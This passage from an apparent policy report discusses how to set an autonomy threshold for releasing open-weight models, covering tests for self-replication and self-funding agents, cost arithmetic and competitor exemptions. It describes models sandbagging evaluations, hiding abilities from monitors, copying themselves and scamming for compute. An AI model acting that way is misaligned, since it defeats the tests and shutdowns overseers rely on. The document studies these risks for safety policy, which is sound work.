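A model might also do badly on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to, and that they can fail dangerous tasks while performing normally on harmless ones. Even open-weight models several generations behind the frontier could sandbag subtly. AISI could detect sandbagging well in small models from their internal activity. Its methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a complex task with tools, partly because deliberate failures look like honest mistakes.

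There is no good evidence that models have deliberately underperformed on tests unprompted. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform, although in a few cases a model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently. The monitor could read only what the models had written, so it would have missed any intention they did not write down.

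A model that can sustain itself might hide that ability during testing, which makes a pass weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose testers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model could sustain itself, and their test catches nine in ten such models that try their best. A pass would lower the chance to about 2 per cent. If three in ten capable models would deliberately fail the test's tasks, a pass would lower it only to about 8 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but testers cannot rely much on a pass unless they know how often a capable model would hide its ability.

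Open weights let testers examine the model's internal activity and train it on the task until it has little opportunity to hold back. Outsiders can repeat both checks after release, but by then it is too late to withhold the weights.

### What would make a measure trustworthy

Current measures can identify models that are clearly weak. METR reasoned in 2023 that an agent that can't complete simplified versions of the tasks it would need to support itself almost certainly can't do the real ones. But this only works while models fail, and by mid-2025 two frontier models were passing more than 60 per cent of AISI's tasks. If open models stayed about eight months behind, they would have reached that level in early 2026. A developer releasing a leading open model now can't expect the easy tests to rule out self-replication, and there are no harder tests yet for resource acquisition.

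The most useful new test would give an agent a small budget in a contained setting and let it seek paid work, rent computers and replace copies that a mock host shut down, all in a single run. Testers would record its income minus its costs over several weeks, since an agent that breaks even for a day may lose money over a month. Cloud and payment companies would need to help, because only they know how their checks respond to a suspicious customer. Different teams should also get similar results with the same model, which the Fudan and Shanghai teams did not with Qwen2.5-72B.

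Testers would also need more attempts. Nine successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60 to 98 per cent. Qwen3.5-35B had no successes in 25 attempts, which is still compatible with a rate as high as 13 per cent. Long tests are expensive, so a developer may have to apply the cut-off to the upper end of the range and accept that it will sometimes withhold a harmless model.

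Researchers could measure how often testers miss sandbagging by training a capable model to fail on purpose and checking whether testers who don't know about the training notice. AISI has done some of this work. If testers caught such models nearly every time, a pass would deserve much more weight.

Gains after release may be the easiest of these to measure, because old open weights stay available. METR estimated a time horizon for gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and testers could repeat the measurement every few months with the newest scaffolds and published fine-tuned versions. If the horizon tripled in a year, developers could use that result to decide how much margin to leave below a limit. Little change would make OpenAI's expectation about fine-tuning much more plausible, and a score at release would then be a reasonable guide to what users could do with the model later.

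## How an autonomy threshold could be written: a worked example

A developer could write an autonomy threshold now but would have to guess several of the numbers. The rule in this table is an illustration that no company has adopted, and every input in the last column is an assumption.

| Part | Draft rule | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Copies of an agent pay for their own computing and start new copies faster than hosts close them | Each copy rents eight chips at $2 an hour and earns $480 a day |
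| Indicator | 30 contained runs in which a fine-tuned model must set up, pay for, maintain and restore itself, plus its time horizon | Testers can match what skilled outsiders would do soon after release |
| Cut-off | One complete success, or a 50 per cent time horizon of 14 hours | Danger begins at 40 hours, horizons double every four months, and gains after release are worth six months of progress |
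| Consequence | The developer withholds the weights | Nobody has already published an equally capable model |

### The harm: copies that pay for themselves

Eight rented GPUs, the chips that run most large models, cost 8 × $2 × 24 = $384 a day. An agent that earns $480 has $96 left over. After four days it has saved $384, enough to pay for a copy's first day, and from then on the copy has to support itself. If R is what a copy earns in a day and C is what it costs, each copy can start another one every

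C ÷ (R − C) days

The population grows only if copies last longer, on average, than the time a copy takes to start another, which is four days in this example. At that rate, 100 copies start 25 new ones a day. If copies last eight days before a host closes them, hosts close 12 or 13 a day and the population doubles in about six days. If they last three days, hosts close about 33 a day and the population shrinks.

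Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, give a general version of this condition for agents that work independently:

τ × dN/dt = N × (κq − μ)

N is the number of agents and τ is the length of one attempt to add more. An attempt succeeds with probability q and then adds κ agents on average. Over the same interval, the population loses a fraction μ of its members. In the example, τ is one day, κq is 0.25, and μ is one divided by the average life in days. Gains and losses are both proportional to N, so ten thousand independent agents are no more likely to grow in number than ten.

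Four days is a minimum. If hosts close copies at random and each closed copy loses its savings, copies have to last nearly six days on average. The minimum is also sensitive to small changes in the agent's finances. It would rise to nine days if the agent spent another $48 a day on tools, fees and failed work, and fall to two if it earned a fifth more.

Current evidence falls far short of these figures. The agent that reportedly made $200 in a week by publishing blog posts earned about $29 a day, roughly a thirteenth of the daily cost of eight GPUs. That would pay for running a small model on one cheap chip, with almost nothing left for copies. The arithmetic doesn't show how much damage a growing population would do. A developer who adopts this definition assumes that growth nobody can stop is bad enough to prevent.

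### What the test would measure

The draft rule uses the contained earning test proposed in the previous section, with a fine-tuned model and runs of four weeks. A run would succeed only if the model set itself up on a new machine, restored itself after testers closed its host, and earned at least as much as it spent. A restored copy would have to include the weights, software and working environment, which is how Liu and colleagues define a replica. Crawley and Tanaka usefully add that a new agent counts only if it can help add further agents.

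The instructions affect the score. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), which tested agents on ordinary server-management tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini replicated itself in 90 per cent of runs under the standard instructions. When the instructions forbade it to use up the cluster's resources, the rate fell to 20 per cent. Anyone who downloads an open model can write its instructions, so testers should tell it to keep itself running, and should record the highest replication rate they can get.

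Testers also have to decide whom they are imitating. Zhang's attacker profile, which covers attributes such as skill, money and time, is meant for people seeking weapons or breaking into networks. It also suits someone who launches a self-sustaining agent, but this person need not intend any harm, so testers can't assume that such people are rare. The example could use a skilled team with a month and the million-dollar computing budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models trail the leaders, testers try several agents working together and connect whatever tools would help most.

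Testing agents in groups matters because they may succeed together where one would fail. Crawley and Tanaka show that collaboration can create a critical population size, below which the population shrinks and above which it grows, even if each agent's ability stays the same. Suppose a successful joint attempt adds half a new agent per member, and the population loses a tenth of its members in the same period. The population then grows if more than 20 per cent of attempts succeed. If one agent alone succeeds 15 per cent of the time and a team of 50 succeeds 25 per cent of the time, testing one agent would not reveal that the population could grow.

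They propose deploying larger and larger groups in controlled environments to estimate the critical size, and repeating the estimate for each generation of models. Their deliberately simple theory assumes that a large group loses the same share of its members as a small one, though large groups may be easier to spot. Still, the developer of an open model has more reason to test large groups before release because, unlike the developer of a hosted model, it can't limit how many agents run at once.

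### What a pass is worth

Suppose the model fails all 30 runs. A model with a true success rate of p would do that with probability (1 − p)^30, which is 5 per cent when p is about 9.5 per cent, so testers could be fairly confident only that the true rate was below about 10 per cent. That is not very reassuring for an open release, because if 50 people each launched an agent with a 10 per cent chance of supporting itself, at least one agent would almost certainly succeed. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

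To bring the ceiling down to 1 per cent, testers would need about 300 runs without a success. At the example's prices, a four-week run costs about $10,750 in computing, so 30 runs would cost about $320,000 and 300 runs about $3.2 million, excluding staff. Testers could save money by testing the parts of the task separately first. If a model never restores itself, for example, the full four-week runs are unnecessary.

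### Leaving room for later gains

Users will have better scaffolds a year after release, which testers can't include in their runs. The draft rule therefore adds a cut-off based on the time horizon, because a developer can at least estimate how horizons will grow.

The danger line of 40 hours is a skilled person's working week, one of the markers that *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses when it projects METR's horizons forward. The assumption is that an agent able to finish week-long technical projects half the time could also keep a small online business going. No experiment favours 40 hours over 20 or 80. The release line then depends on how much users could add later:

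release line = danger line ÷ 2^(gains after release ÷ doubling time)

With gains worth six months and a doubling time of four months, the release line is 40 ÷ 2^1.5, or about 14 hours. Other assumptions move it a long way:

| Gains after release | Horizons double every 4 months | Horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Worth 6 months of progress | 14 hours | 22 hours |
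| Worth 12 months of progress | 5 hours | 12 hours |

The six months are a guess, but models have made large gains without new weights. Anthropic researchers tested how well models could install and run a language model on unfamiliar hardware. Success rose from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent when each generation of agents passed its working notes to the next, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report. Nobody has converted a gain like that into months of progress. METR's template calls for new tests at least every six months to catch such improvements, but once the weights are open, the results could only inform the next release.

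One practical advantage of a 14-hour limit is that testers can just about measure it. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and *The Customer Is the Builder* leaves models above that level out of its trend lines. A developer could not check a 40-hour limit directly with METR's current tasks. But 14 is so close to 16 that a model with a time horizon too long to measure reliably would probably count as over the limit by default.

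Others have chosen much lower figures. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) places the danger line at eight hours for hacking and for machine-learning projects, both at 50 per cent success. METR says the draft does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. With the same six-month margin, the release line would be under three hours, which leading closed models had nearly reached by August 2025. The draft explicitly rules out open weights only for models that could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. For hacking, it requires identity checks and monitoring before outside deployment. Nobody can impose those on downloaded copies, so a company following the draft could hardly publish the weights of a model that had reached the hacking line either.

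### Have open models already passed 14 hours?

Nobody has published the measurement that would answer this. *Think Fast* (2026) measured many open models, but without letting them write out their reasoning first. The best, Kimi K2.5, had a horizon of 1.10 minutes, and its successor K2.6 had 0.51 minutes despite doing better on most other benchmarks. Because of that restriction, these figures can't be compared with a 14-hour line. The rule would have to specify how testers run the model, or a developer could meet the limit by choosing a method that understates the model's horizon.

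A rough estimate is possible from closed models. METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours and its middle figure was 71, depending on how it treated cheating. Take Sol as the leading model of that month, let horizons double every four months, and suppose that open models are either eight months behind, as UK AISI estimated for time horizons, or about three, which is nearer to Raschka's figure for general ability. The best open model of December 2026 would then have one of these horizons:

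| METR's figure for Sol | Open models 8 months behind | Open models 3 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 8 hours | 19 hours |
| 71 hours | 50 hours | 119 hours |

Three of the four results are above 14 hours, and two are above the danger line. The best open models have therefore probably crossed the release line, though this estimate is based on one model and two uncertain lags.

Open models have also made some progress towards self-replication. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that the open-weight GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in Anthropic's simplified tests. GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated devices in four of five trials. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that the researchers left out a basic protection, call the result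 an upper bound, and say "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

So far there is no good evidence of an open-weight agent supporting itself for long. If a 50-hour horizon were enough for that, someone would probably have tried it and been noticed, though the models are recent. More likely, the 40-hour threshold measures the wrong thing, because finishing hard technical projects is only part of what an agent must do to support itself.

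### What should follow a failed test

Withholding the weights is the simplest response. The developer can still sell hosted access, so this mainly disadvantages people who need their own copy. If tests show only after release that a model has crossed the threshold, Tse and colleagues would shift to responses by the wider ecosystem. For a self-sustaining agent, that would mean telling cloud and payment companies what warning signs to look for.

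Staged release would make sense if the developer tied the final stage to evidence. In the example, copies multiply only if they last more than four days, so the developer could test its agent against cloud and payment companies that agreed to take part, and publish the weights once those companies were shutting copies down within two days on average. The two-day margin would allow for better agents later. This condition would work for agents that rent their computing. It would not stop a copy running on someone's own hardware, but that copy would still need rented or stolen machines for most of the copies it made.

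Removing specific skills would let the developer publish the rest of the model. Only narrow skills, such as getting through identity checks, would be candidates, because customers want most of the others. Tse and colleagues report that outsiders needed as few as ten unrelated fine-tuning examples to undo leading methods of making models forget. Filtering the training data lasts longer, but a model can still use information it never learned if a document or search tool supplies it, and an agent with a web browser could look up most of what the developer had removed. A developer should therefore count removal as a safeguard only if the fine-tuned model still fails the full test with its tools connected.

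### How much a cyber threshold already covers

An agent that breaks into computers doesn't need to pay for them, so hacking skill can replace income. Crawley and Tanaka make the growth of a population depend on this skill. In the Palisade experiments described by Air and colleagues, agents had to break into a server before they could copy themselves, so the test measured hacking and replication together. The same models also tend to raise both concerns. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2 allowed it to help develop software exploits. Z.AI then delayed releasing the weights of its successor, GLM-5.3, because of hacking skill. For these models, an autonomy threshold would have added little to a strict cyber threshold.

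The overlap is incomplete because some of the skills are much easier than hacking. In Anthropic's tests, a model with only nine billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware, and a model that small is unlikely to reach any company's cyber threshold. Zhou and Freeman's team also expects replication to take different forms, and Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes them on three: a slow population spread over insecure devices, a hacker that breaches data centres quickly, and "a model that scams people for compute credits". A cyber threshold would cover the two that break into machines. It might not cover the scamming model unless the developer treats fraud as a cyber risk, as Meta does, and it would not cover an agent that earns money legally and rents servers.

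Stolen computing is also less useful if it comes from weak devices. Anthropic researchers linked 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each and ran a model of 26 billion parameters on them at 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second, or about 34,000 tokens a day. The researchers estimated, according to 华尔街见闻, that two million such devices would together match about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough for only five of the eight-chip agents in the example. Agents on stolen devices would be slow but hard to remove, since nobody could stop them all by shutting one company's accounts. Agents on rented chips would be faster and easier to cut off. A developer would need the cyber threshold to cover agents on stolen devices and the autonomy threshold to cover agents on rented chips.

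Models that program well also tend to hack well, so few would earn enough from software work to cover their own costs and still be poor at finding security flaws. The autonomy threshold would be most useful when a developer had deliberately weakened a model's hacking skill to get it under the cyber limit. The weakened model might pass its cyber tests and still be able to write software for clients, rent servers and replace lost copies of itself.

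### The cost to useful agents

Almost any good coding agent would eventually cross the 14-hour line. METR's tasks are mostly jobs such as writing a function or training a classifier, as Nguyen and Fithian note, so making a model a better programming assistant directly raises its horizon. If that line alone decided releases, it would rule out much of what makes open models worth publishing, including tools that defenders use to repair software.

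Resource acquisition should separate dangerous agents from useful ones better. A company that uses an agent to run its servers supplies the account and the budget, so the agent rarely needs to find its own income. The separation isn't perfect, though. An agent that runs an online shop has to find customers and pay suppliers, and keeping a service alive when machines fail is ordinary engineering, which is why Liu and colleagues could test replication by asking agents to keep a service available. Each ability is common in useful software, but fewer useful agents would have to earn enough money, pay their own running costs and come back after somebody shut them down, all in one run.

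A month-long run can also reveal weaknesses that time horizons don't capture. Qu and colleagues point out that agents build on their own earlier output, so small mistakes accumulate over long jobs, and that existing benchmarks don't measure income and running costs together. For example, an agent with a 20-hour horizon might lose track of its accounts after three days, while one with a six-hour horizon might run a simple but profitable website for months. The 14-hour line would block the first agent and allow the second, even though the second is the one that might keep operating without its owner. The month-long run would reverse both decisions.

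The full run needs a realistic imitation of clients, banks and hosts, which nobody has built. A crude one might overrate agents whose tricks would fail in the real world or underrate agents that would do well there. One lucky success in 30 would also be enough to withhold a model. That is strict, but a developer can repeat the test and publish the model later if the success turns out to be a test error.

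### If competitors publish anyway

A single developer's threshold delays access only until someone else publishes a comparable model. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats each source of a substitute as a separate channel and adds up the rates at which they produce one. Suppose three developers each publish a model of the relevant ability about once a year, at random times. The average wait for such a model is then four months. If one developer adopts the threshold, the average wait rises by two months, to six, and if a second does too, it rises by another six months, to twelve. A developer acting alone therefore bears the full commercial cost for the smallest part of the benefit, which is a good reason to prefer a shared standard or a law.

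A developer could add an exemption that lets it publish if an equally capable model is already public. METR's draft framework applies a similar idea to security, requiring protection against theft only for models at least as capable as some open-weight model. The exemption is sensible in principle, but developers could abuse it by pointing to any strong rival. Commey notes that a substitute has to be adequate for the particular capability, so a model might replace another at finding software flaws but not at carrying out an intrusion unaided. Similarly, a rival's good coding scores would not show that it could support itself. The exemption should apply only if the public model has done at least as well as the developer's model in the same test runs.

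Even then, another release could add some danger by bringing in new deployers and giving cloud companies another type of agent to recognise. If agents built on different models worked together, a second release could also push their combined numbers over Crawley and Tanaka's critical population size, which neither population would reach alone. Nobody has tested this outside their theory, so it is a reason for caution about the exemption, but not for dropping it.

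The exemption would currently cover much of the replication ability that Anthropic tested, because GLM-5.2 is already public. It would not cover self-funding, because no test has shown that any public model can earn enough to support itself for long. A rule based only on replication would therefore protect very little, while one based on self-funding could still make a difference.

### The version that holds up best

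After these objections, the 14-hour line works better as a reason to run tests than as a reason to withhold weights. It is cheap to check, and a developer whose model is well below it can reasonably skip the expensive part. Replication alone is a poor deciding measure, because useful agents have the ability and public models are already close to it. The strongest version of the rule gives the final decision to the full run:

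- A developer runs the full test on any model with a horizon of 14 hours or more, or whose horizon it can't measure.
- It withholds the weights if the fine-tuned model, alone or in a group, supports itself and replaces a closed copy in any of 30 runs.
- It keeps a separate cyber threshold for models that could take computing power without paying.
- It publishes later if cloud and payment companies show in trials that they close copies well before the copies can pay for replacements.
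- It makes an exception only for a model that does no better than one already public, on the same test.

This version would not apply to most coding agents, but it would still apply to a model whose hacking skill the developer had reduced. Its main weakness is that the full test has not been built. Until it is, a developer could run the parts that exist, such as RepliBench's tasks for obtaining computing power, and offer any model that completes most of them only through a hosted service. This crude substitute would sometimes hold back a harmless model, but the developer could still release its weights once a better test showed that it fell below the threshold.
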